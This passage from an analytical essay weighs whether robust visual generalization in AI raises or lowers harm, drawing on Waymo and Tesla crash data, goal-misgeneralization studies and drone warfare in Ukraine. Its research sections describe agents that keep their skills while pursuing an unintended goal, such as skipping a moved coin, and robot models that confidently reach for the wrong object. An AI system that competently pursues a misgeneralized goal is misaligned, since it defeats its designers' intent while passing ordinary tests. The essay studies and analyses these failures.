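| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, and they cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo's researchers weight the human figures towards the districts where the company's cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both groups. The average police-reported crash in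 the US involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by the miles all the cars drove, and comparing the result with Waymo's rate, would make its fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

Another adjustment favours Waymo. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to roughly 74%. The company does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag, and its cars' rate of airbag crashes is still 82% lower.

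The estimate for serious injuries rests on very few events. Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human-driver benchmark. The underlying average could plausibly be nearly nine, with only three occurring by chance, but nine would still be about 85% below the benchmark. The small count therefore matters less than whether the human drivers are a fair comparison.

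San Francisco's benchmark, the estimated crash rate for human drivers, deserves the closest look. The city accounts for roughly three-fifths of the injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, mostly because its benchmark is more than three times that of Phoenix. Even if the true human rate in San Francisco were only half the published one, Waymo's cars would still have had 80% fewer injury crashes there.

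Waymo acknowledges several gaps in the comparison. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and because crash rates are higher late at night, it could favour the cars or count against them depending on when they operate. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old vehicles. This is appropriate for estimating the cars' effect on today's roads, but it does not show that they are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car, or than a professional taxi driver. Waymo can also suspend its service in a storm, while other people still have to drive home. If it did this before June 2026, as it did in November, its cars avoided some of the conditions in which the human drivers crashed.

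Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates called Waymo's data incomplete when the company published an earlier update covering 170 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, agrees that the cars crash less often than people but finds the comparison difficult. Its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not miles. Waymo volunteers its mileage and other companies don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate how often their driverless cars crash. The favourable evidence therefore covers only Waymo and can't be extended to the whole industry.

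None of these objections seems strong enough to reverse the result for Waymo. The human rate of injury crashes would have to be less than a fifth of the published figure to erase the difference. If the published rates are right, Waymo reduces injury crashes overall as long as more than 18% of its miles replace human driving.

Waymo's history gives some idea of how the crash rate has changed as deployment has grown. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the fleet's first 7.14 million driverless miles, through October 2023. The cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put the total distance at 127 million miles by September 2025, and its *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026)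 put it at 220 million by March 2026. In the next three months the fleet drove about 51 million more, roughly seven times its total through October 2023.

The crash rate did not fall during this expansion. It is now 0.67 over the fleet's whole history, but the cars have not necessarily become less safe, because the early figure reflects only about three crashes and the mix of cities has changed. Cumulative injury crashes rose from about three to about 180, so premise 3 is correct in the narrow sense that wider deployment brought many more accidents involving autonomous cars. At the benchmark rate, however, human drivers would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes over the same 271 million miles.

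This history does not provide a value for ε, because deployment grew about 38-fold without any visible fall in the rate. The model's smooth relationship may be wrong. A company or regulator could instead consider a car safe enough to use without a driver once its rate falls below a threshold. Growth after that would depend mostly on money, permits and the supply of cars, rather than on further gains in safety. If so, improvements in vision would affect deployment mainly by bringing a car's rate below the threshold in a new condition, such as snow.

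The existing human and Waymo data are also least informative about snow, because the five areas in the comparison have no appreciable snowfall. A company's average crash rate can rise when it enters a harder environment, even if its cars have become no worse anywhere. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in clear weather with 0.7 injury crashes per million, then adds 10 million miles in snow with 2.8 per million. Its average rises from 0.7 to 0.89. If human drivers in the same snow would have had 5 per million, the extra miles still prevent 22 crashes, provided that they all replace human driving. If the human rate in snow were 2, or if most of the passengers would otherwise have stayed at home, the extra miles would add crashes. The first winters in Denver and Detroit therefore matter, and a single national average would hide their results.

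### Tesla in glare and fog

NHTSA's investigation of FSD began with four crashes. When the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, involving one death and one injury. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the earlier stage (NHTSA, 2026).

FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost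 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing the camera signal, called direct photon counting, eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which vehicles.

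In July the agency sent Tesla a 24-part request for information. One item concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) points out that this directs the investigation towards the decision to remove radar. It also notes that an engineering analysis is the last investigative step. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. Since then, NHTSA has announced neither a recall nor the closing of the case.

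Nine crashes cannot show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, because the crash rate also depends on how many miles FSD has driven in fog. In its July request, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. This would supply part of the missing data, but NHTSA did not ask for a breakdown by weather. Even with a complete breakdown, the comparison would require the human crash rate in the same conditions.

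The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A letter from Senator Markey's office raises the related concern that Tesla's published safety statistics may omit some of the worst crashes, because a car may send the company no data if the crash destroys its communications equipment.

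Because these cars are already on the road, research on visual generalization looks more like an overdue fix for them than a cause of accidents, as long as drivers keep supervising as carefully as before.

### When supervisors relax

Over-reliance occurs when people trust an automated system more than its performance warrants. Supervisors have little reason to keep watching a system that seldom fails, so better vision could make over-reliance worse. In *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits*, Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020) present an algorithm that switches between a cautious controller and a more effective but riskier one. In their statement on broader impacts, they warn that making AI systems safer may worsen over-reliance, and they want users to understand that an improvement makes hazards less likely but does not eliminate them.

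The deployment model needs only a small change to include this effect. For a supervised car, let *q* be the number of failures per million miles that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and *m* the probability that the driver does not step in in time. The crash rate is then

*r* = *q m*.

Suppose a car has 100 such failures per million miles and its driver misses 2% of them, causing two crashes. Better vision then halves the failures to 50. If the driver becomes less attentive and misses 3%, crashes fall to 1.5, but if the driver misses 6%, they rise to three. As with deployment, the outcome depends on which factor changes more. The two effects also multiply, because a car whose crash rate rises through inattention may be on sale to more people, since its failures are rarer.

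Over-reliance cannot push the crash rate above the failure rate, because *m* cannot exceed 1. Once the car in the example has fewer than two failures per million miles, it is safer than it was at the start even if the driver is asleep. The danger lies between the starting failure rate and that threshold, where the car drives well enough that the driver stops paying attention but still fails too often to go unsupervised. Visual failures are especially hard to handle in this range because they come in clusters. A driver who has watched a car handle dusk and light rain for months has some reason to expect that it will handle fog, and little practice at taking over when it doesn't.

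Crash evidence is consistent with this account but does not measure it. NHTSA told Tesla in July that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Either could involve over-reliance. But a late warning would also give an attentive driver less time to react, and low sun can blind drivers as well as cameras.

Klender reported for the news site Teslarati that an earlier NHTSA analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, found signs that drivers in crashes may have been complying with the car's system for keeping them engaged. The agency set out to examine whether Autopilot might add to the risk by "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision". If so, a driver can satisfy the car's checks without being ready to take over. Both investigations begin with crashes, so to estimate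 how *m* changes with *q*, researchers would also have to observe drivers on the many trips that end safely, before and after the system improves.

One reply is that full automation solves the problem by removing the supervisor. A Waymo car has no driver whose attention could lapse, and a Cybercab has no steering wheel. In the model, this sets *m* to 1, so crashes fall in proportion to failures. Waymo's record suggests that a driverless service can make failures rare enough for this to work, at least on city streets without snow.

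But without a supervisor, nobody catches the failures that the supervisor would have caught. The improved car has 50 failures per million miles, and its driver misses 3% of them, which results in 1.5 crashes. A driverless version would need fewer than 1.5 failures per million miles to do better, about 33 times fewer than the supervised car has. A company that mistakes a low crash rate under supervision for a low failure rate could remove the driver much too early. Tests that count only crashes would not reveal the mistake, because the drivers would have kept most failures from becoming crashes.

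A driverless car can also fail without crashing. If it cannot interpret a scene, it can stop. This is often safest for its passengers, but the stopped car may block a bus or an ambulance. The cars that stalled in San Francisco's rain would not appear in a table of injury crashes unless someone had been hurt. Better vision could reduce such stoppages, but a policy that keeps driving in an unfamiliar scene is an improvement only if it interprets the scene correctly.

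## How a policy that generalizes can still be unsafe

The deployment model assumes that better visual generalization lowers the crash rate. Most benchmarks instead measure how often a policy finishes its task or how much reward it collects. Those figures can improve while the crash rate stays the same or rises. An operator who widened the operating domain because of them would add hours of use without the expected fall in crashes per hour.

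### Pursuing the wrong goal well

In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts at the left of the level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

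Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in a new situation a policy keeps its skills but acts as if it had a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. An agent that died or got stuck would have shown a failure of capability instead. "Goal" here describes behavior and does not imply that the agent has desires. On every training level, "reach the coin" and "go right" called for the same actions, so an agent earned the same reward whichever goal it had learned.

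Moving the coin changes the layout rather than the appearance, so a benchmark that varies only appearance would not reveal the problem. If the background turns purple but the coin stays at the right-hand end, an agent that ignores coins can score as well as one that seeks them. Training the agent that ignores coins to handle a purple background would only make it run past moved coins in more surroundings.

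The ambiguity can also be visual. In a maze experiment, the same researchers rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, and the agents chose the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training can help keep a policy from learning the wrong goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a policy with the wrong goal can remain after training if the levels that would reveal the error are rare enough.

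In one example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in one corner. It scores 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99. A training process that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore accept this one. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes after training, the policy's average drops to 0.10.

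In two of the three games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, agents trained on randomly sampled levels kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the third, 1% was enough. They also studied methods that train more often on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score and the policy's own. A mouse that ignores displaced cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is displaced, so it gets more practice on them. When 1% of levels were revealing, every regret-based method they tried solved the corner maze. But these methods need a good estimate of the best achievable score, and in a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than random sampling because its estimates were poor.

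Large robot models make comparable mistakes. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on simulated pick-up tasks, where each succeeded at least 98% of the time under the original instructions. When they named a different object in the same scene, the robots still went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. They also tested two of the models on physical arms. One completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of trials and with the requested object in 5.8%, and the other did so in 90.8% and 3.3%.

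In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, or 29 on a stricter count, even though the model's attention had shifted to the object's new position. Attention here means the weights that determine which parts of the image inform the model's processing of a word.

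To find out whether the model used that information, Zhang and colleagues blocked two internal routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time. Successful reaches fell from 29 to 0 when they blocked the route that passes through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route, which bypasses it. The model was using what it saw, but a memorized link between the instruction and a location usually overrode it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the shortcut, because the memorized location was correct. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised task success on a benchmark of moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining.

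The two studies report different behavior from π0.5 when the instruction changes. Jiang and colleagues found that it mostly went for the scene's original target, while Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. Differences in the scenes or in the model's training may explain this. In both studies, though, a robot with a near-perfect score on familiar tasks mostly went to the wrong place.

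Better vision could make this kind of error more harmful. If a robot arm goes for the wrong object, such as a pan of hot oil, poor vision in dim light may stop it from grasping the pan. An arm that works equally well in any light could pick it up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note in their impact statement that making capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could worsen outcomes. None of these experiments measured harm, so how often it would happen is unknown.

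### Ignoring too much

Visual generalization requires a policy to act the same way when irrelevant details change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that image classifiers can also ignore details that matter. The researchers could alter the content that determined the correct label of almost any image without changing the network's internal activity. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that training a classifier to disregard small changes, as a defence against errors they cause, made it more likely to disregard a small change that turned the image into something else.

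For a policy, the cost is easy to calculate. Suppose that a red signal means stop and a green one means go, and that training has made the policy respond identically to both images. Then π(stop | red) equals π(stop | green), and

π(stop | red) + π(go | green) ≤ 1.

If both signals are equally common, the policy can be right at most half the time, however good the rest of its vision is.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes an attempt to protect SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model used to control a robot arm, against disruptive lighting by training it on images with randomly altered colours, brightness and sharpness. In simulation this seemed to work. On one set of tasks, random spotlights cut the ordinary model's success rate from 89.4% to 7.8%, while the retrained model scored 91.6%. But the retrained model did equally well when the researchers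 removed all colour from its images, which suggests that it had stopped using colour.

This did not lower benchmark scores because the tasks seldom require a robot to distinguish objects that differ only in colour. Watanabe and colleagues then had a physical arm pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. In normal light, the ordinary model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the retrained one in 48.8%. The retrained model grasped the wrong ball in nine in ten of its failures.

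The remedy was to keep hue unchanged and vary only the other properties. Success rose to 95.0% in normal light and was 88.8% under the disruptive light. However, the evidence of damage comes mainly from SmolVLA. A second model, π0.5, already confused the colours without the altered images, and its success fell only from 47.5% to 40.0%.

Coloured balls are also an imperfect stand-in for traffic signals. A car without colour vision could often tell red from green by which lamp was lit. Position would not help it with a single flashing lamp, which in the US means stop if it is red and proceed with caution if it is yellow. But hue never matters to the task in KAGE-Bench's platform game. A policy that discarded hue would probably generalize better there, and an operator could not tell from the score alone that the same training might be unsafe for a car.

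One approach is to train for both requirements at once. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) add two terms to the usual training objective. One penalizes a policy for changing its actions when only the background or distracting objects change, and the other rewards it for changing its actions when the target object moves. In simulation, this raised average success under unfamiliar visual conditions by 16.6 percentage points for π0.5 and 9.1 for another model, compared with standard training.

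Someone still has to specify which changes matter, and *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) points out that this depends on the task and the robot's state. The colour of a ball is irrelevant if it is the only ball on the table, but essential if the instruction is to take the red one. A designer who gets this wrong can train the policy to ignore information it later needs.

### Carrying on after failure

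A robot that stops when it cannot interpret a scene at least makes its failure visible, but the trained policies in KAGE-Bench mostly kept moving under image filters. The average distance they covered fell by 11.7%, from 431 to 381 units, while their success rate fell by 86.8%. A filter that darkens the edges of the picture reduced distance by only 2.2% but success by 80%.

Part of the contrast comes from the 490-unit threshold for success, since a figure that always stopped at 480 would lose little distance but never succeed. Cherepanov and colleagues also recorded each run's best values, so the best distance and the best success rate may come from different moments in training. But many real tasks have a similar threshold. For example, a robot that carries a nut to within a centimetre of the peg has made nearly all the right movements but has still failed to fit the nut.

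If an operator monitored only motion, with an alarm set to sound when distance fell by a quarter, none of the nine filters would trigger it, even though they cut success by between 34% and 99%. Tracking reward would probably reveal the problem, because the average score, which is negative due to penalties for jumping and delay, fell from −205 to −652 under the filters. But reward can also mislead. Always pressing right and jump succeeds more often than the trained policies do under most filters, yet it scores far worse, at about −5,000.

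Outside a game, there may be no running score to monitor, so an operator needs another way to check the result, such as whether the nut is on the peg, preferably using a sensor other than the camera that misled the policy. Without such a check, a robot can perform the movements of a task with no object in its gripper. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that reached for a bottle of salad dressing and closed its gripper on air after the researchers removed the bottle. The model also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that, in a test with a single object on the table, the robot grasped the object almost unconditionally, though it should have held back whenever the object was not the one requested.

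A policy can also move smoothly and confidently while failing at its task. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA to pick one of five objects from a simulated table. With familiar pairings of object and place, it took the right object in 44% of trials and grasped at least something in 57%. With unfamiliar pairings, it never took the right object but still grasped something in 31%. When it failed in tests with more scattered objects, they mostly saw "smooth and confident grasping motions toward seemingly arbitrary locations", so a supervisor who waits for hesitation would step in too late.

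### What an average leaves out

Success rates weight all failures equally. Suppose a kitchen robot fails 100 times in 1,000 tasks, mostly by dropping spoons, and one failure burns somebody. After an upgrade, it fails 50 times in another 1,000 tasks, and three failures burn somebody. The success rate has risen from 90% to 95%, but burns have tripled. An operator who saw only the success rate could reasonably decide to buy more of these robots without knowing that the upgrade had made burns more frequent.

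Averaging over conditions also hides differences between them. In KAGE-Bench, distracting figures and shapes had a moderate effect on average, but that average combines 27 kinds of other character, which did no damage, with seven shapes identical to the player's, which cut success by 92%. An average gain from training can likewise hide losses. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) estimates that varying the appearance of training images raised robots' success by an average of 10 percentage points but lowered it on some tasks. A company that uses its robots for one of those tasks would be worse off with this training.

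Very rare failures may not appear in a test at all. If a policy completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A perfect result in 500 trials is therefore compatible with about one failure in every 170, which would be intolerable for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Testers can look for rare failures by staging hazards, but they also need trials under ordinary conditions, because staged tests don't estimate how often the machine will fail in normal use.

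### Detecting unfamiliar input

If a system can recognise that it is in unfamiliar conditions, it can slow down, stop or call for help. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, measure unfamiliarity by disagreement. They train several *critics*, networks that each estimate how much reward a policy will go on to collect. Training makes the critics accurate on data from the normal simulator and pushes their estimates apart on data from an altered one. With *N* critics whose estimates *Q*ᵢ average *Q̄*, the disagreement is the variance

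σ² = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*Q*ᵢ − *Q̄*)².

Estimates of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 from five critics have a variance of 0.4, while estimates of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 have the same average but a variance of 32. Danesh and colleagues compute this variance on a small set of data from the place where they want to use the robot. They release the policy only when the variance is below a threshold. Until then, they widen the range of simulated conditions, retrain and check again. They report reliable detection in simulation and with a four-legged robot. Their method checks for changes in physics rather than appearance, and it runs before release, so it would need to be extended to monitor a camera during operation.

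Detecting unusual images suits fog and glare better than it suits the other problems. Tesla's software is meant to recognise when the camera view has deteriorated, and NHTSA is investigating whether it does so in time. But a detector that looks for strange images could easily fail to flag a coin in the middle of a level, because the coin and the game are both familiar. Red and blue balls are also familiar, and a detector that works from the output of an encoder that has discarded colour cannot register a change from one to the other.

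False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of ordinary scenes. In 100,000 scenes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. A supervisor who has checked about twenty false alarms for every real one may stop checking, and a driverless car that stops at every alarm will block a lot of traffic.

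### Guards on the final command

A separate safety guard can limit a driving system's commands without judging whether a scene is unfamiliar. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached such a guard to a trained driving system without retraining it. The guard checks each command just before it reaches the simulated car. Five rules limit the command according to obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and the grip available for steering. If the command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies all the rules.

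The red-light rule shows how this works. A car that can brake at *a* metres per second squared and is *d* metres from the stop line can still stop if its speed is no more than

*v* = √(2*ad*).

With *a* = 4 and *d* = 20, the safe speed is about 12.6 metres per second, or 46 km/h. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the driving system commands more throttle, the guard brakes instead and leaves the steering unchanged. Below the safe speed, it lets the command through unless another rule applies.

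Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the system on 100 pairs of short simulated routes, with three runs of each. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard on the same road, but one used unfamiliar objects and arrangements.

| | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
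| Driving Score | 79.5 | 80.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 |

The guard raised clean completion by 10.6 percentage points on unfamiliar routes and lowered it by one point, or only about three runs in 300, on familiar ones. On another benchmark of familiar scenarios, success fell further, from 99.0% to 94.8%. The main benchmark's figures without the guard come from its public leaderboard, so other differences between the two sets of runs could account for part of the change on that benchmark.

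Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs ran out of time. The extra delay offset the avoided collisions in Driving Score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions. The score barely changed on the unfamiliar routes, so here too an average hid a change that matters for safety.

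The guard also depends on perception. Radar let it brake for some objects that the camera system did not recognise, but the red-light rule works only if some component detects the red light. If excessive invariance had erased the difference between red and green, the rule would not have applied when it was needed. The guard cannot plan a path around a hazard either. When the driving system planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car.

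Whether such a guard raises safety without raising general capability depends on what counts as capability. A method that improved only visual generalization would help only in unfamiliar scenes, yet it would plainly make the policy more capable. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues therefore use too weak a test when they argue that a layer that helped everywhere would simply be a better policy, whereas one that helps only in unfamiliar driving behaves as a safety constraint should.

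A better test is whether the machine can now do something it could not do before. The guard only removes commands from the set the car may execute, so it adds no manoeuvres or perception. With the detection method of Danesh and colleagues, by contrast, a warning from the critics leads to more training and a more capable policy. But the guard still helps the car finish more unfamiliar routes, which gives its operator a reason to widen the operating domain. In that sense it contributes to deployment as better vision does, though it lowers the collision rate directly.

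The guard's rules are also specific to civilian traffic, such as stopping for red lights and yielding to pedestrians. Someone who wants a vehicle to cause harm has little use for them and could leave the guard off, because it is a separate module. Doing so would not impair the underlying driving system's vision.

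## How robust perception reaches weapons and surveillance

Premise 4 is that gains in visual generalization reach people who would misuse them. Much of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies fit cheap drones with cameras and small computers. The rest comes from studies of who uses and funds research on computer vision, the field of extracting information from images.

### Lawful and unlawful users

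Armies are the best-documented users, but an army's use of a method is not in itself misuse. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack military targets but limits the civilian harm they may cause in doing so. It forbids them to attack civilians deliberately or to strike without distinguishing civilians from soldiers. An army can therefore lawfully use a drone to hit a tank in an invading column, but not to hit a family's car. Criminal gangs have no lawful targets, but the same rules bind armed groups that fight in a war. The government they fight will usually prosecute them even if they follow those rules.

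The same software can serve all of them. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a Ukrainian kit that recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. A commander could use the ability to recognise civilian vehicles either to spare them or to attack them. Establishing misuse therefore requires evidence of how an army uses vision research, as well as evidence that the research reaches it.

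### From a published method to a fielded system

To turn a paper into a working weapon, someone has to write code, train a model, package the model with hardware, and then fit the package to a machine.

Code is the easiest part to obtain and may be the least useful. To use an idea from KAGE-Bench or STARWM in a drone, an engineer would have to rewrite code made for a game or a simulator. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, describes drone software in which a neural network only finds and classifies objects in the camera image. Conventional software then estimates where the objects are, ranks them and steers. Latent Space Perturbation trains the part of a network that chooses actions, so it has no obvious place in such a system. A method that kept an object detector working in fog would fit much better.

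Engineers also have little reason to start from a research team's code when they can download mature tools. Scaleout tested its system with a widely used family of detection models. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers increasingly build on open-source vision frameworks and existing models because this is fast and cheap, and low cost matters for a machine that may fly only once.

Preparing the data to train these models takes a lot of work. According to CSIS, no commercial product could pick out Russian equipment in drone footage when the full-scale invasion began in 2022. A group of volunteers, who later became a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. These models became much less useful after Russian forces withdrew from the north and their vehicles stopped moving freely on the highways. Drone footage showed the same kinds of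 vehicle from other angles and at other sizes and resolutions. The team dealt with this visual shift by gathering and labelling new images. Volunteers and companies helped with the labelling, following common rules that covered such things as the season. The team also kept some images out of training, including some of repainted and half-hidden vehicles, to test whether a model worked on new material.

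A company can then combine the trained model with a small computer and sometimes a camera, and sell the result as a module for many kinds of drone. One Ukrainian module costs $50 to $100. Fitting a module to a new type of drone still requires manual adjustment, which takes several weeks to a month for the kit that also recognises civilian cars. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), a sales brochure, advertises ready-made vision and drone components as "turning months of integration into days". If this vendor's claim is even roughly right, this stage will soon require much less expertise.

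The last stage can be slow for reasons unrelated to vision. An older drone from the US company Skydio did badly in Ukraine in 2022 because Russian jamming cut its radio link, and Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times while developing a successor. Another US company, Shield AI, spent eight months of 2024 changing its V-BAT drone before it passed Ukrainian jamming tests (Fortune, 2025). An army must also choose to buy the product. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

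Some of the technology was first built for civilian use. Skydio first developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones and used it to follow athletes. Scaleout, which grew out of Uppsala University in 2018, applied machine learning to trucks and commercial fleets until Russia's invasion of Ukraine led it to turn to defence, according to Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026). These histories support premise 4 in a general way, since skills and software built for civilian customers reached armed forces, but they do not show that any particular paper contributed. Such proof is rare because developers of military and surveillance products publish so little that outsiders often cannot trace a technique to the product that uses it, as Garcia and Katirai (2026) explain in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*.

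### Drone strikes in Ukraine

The best-known figures on how onboard vision improves weapons are for small attack drones that a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. With the guidance software that CSIS describes, the pilot finds and confirms the target, and the software then tracks it in the image and steers the final approach. Because a person chooses the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system under the definition used here.

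CSIS reports that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. What this means for the number of drones used follows from a short calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts *E* is one, plus a further *E* in the fraction 1 − *p* of cases where the first attempt fails:

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, so *E* = 1/*p*.

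| Who steers the final approach | Success per attempt | Expected attempts per hit | Chance that two attempts are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 | 19–36% |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 51–75% |
| Onboard software | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | 91–96% |

CSIS says that attackers can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Eight or nine attempts correspond to a success rate of 11–12.5%, which fits the calculation if the earlier rate was near the bottom of its 10–20% range. The study's other summary, that strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed, fits only the top of the range. A rise to 70–80% is a factor of 3.5 to 4 from 20%, but a factor of seven or eight from 10%. The gain also depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying. Compared with the highly skilled pilots in the table, the software raises the success rate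 by a factor of only about 1.4 to 2.7.

These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. Several people from different organisations agreed on them, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody ran a controlled trial. The standard for a hit was also loose, since Ukrainian forces expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A manual mission can fail long before the final approach, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit if the 70–80% figure covers only missions in which the pilot had already found a target and switched the software on.

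Attempts are not fully independent either. Suppose the software succeeds 90% of the time in clear air and 30% of the time in fog, and half of all targets appear in each. A hit then takes an average of 1.1 attempts in clear air and 3.3 in fog, or 2.2 across all targets. Using the average success rate of 60% would give an estimate of only 1.7.

### How much of the gain comes from vision

CSIS credits the improvement to the drone no longer needing a steady radio link, which the enemy can jam, or constant control by a pilot, who may be tired or poorly trained. Vision made both changes possible, because the software has to track a target that grows and turns in the image as the drone approaches. But it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from handling unfamiliar light or weather.

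An invented example shows why the gain from better visual generalization could be small. Suppose the radio link survives the final approach in 40% of manual missions and the pilot steers correctly in 40% of those, for a success rate of 16%. Software that needs neither the link nor the pilot, and holds the target 75% of the time, raises the rate to 75%. Better visual generalization might then raise it to 85%, which reduces the expected attempts per success only from 1.33 to 1.18. In fog, though, it might raise the rate from 25% to 50%, which halves the expected attempts from four to two. To find the real values, a tester would have to fly the same drone in the same conditions with more and less robust vision.

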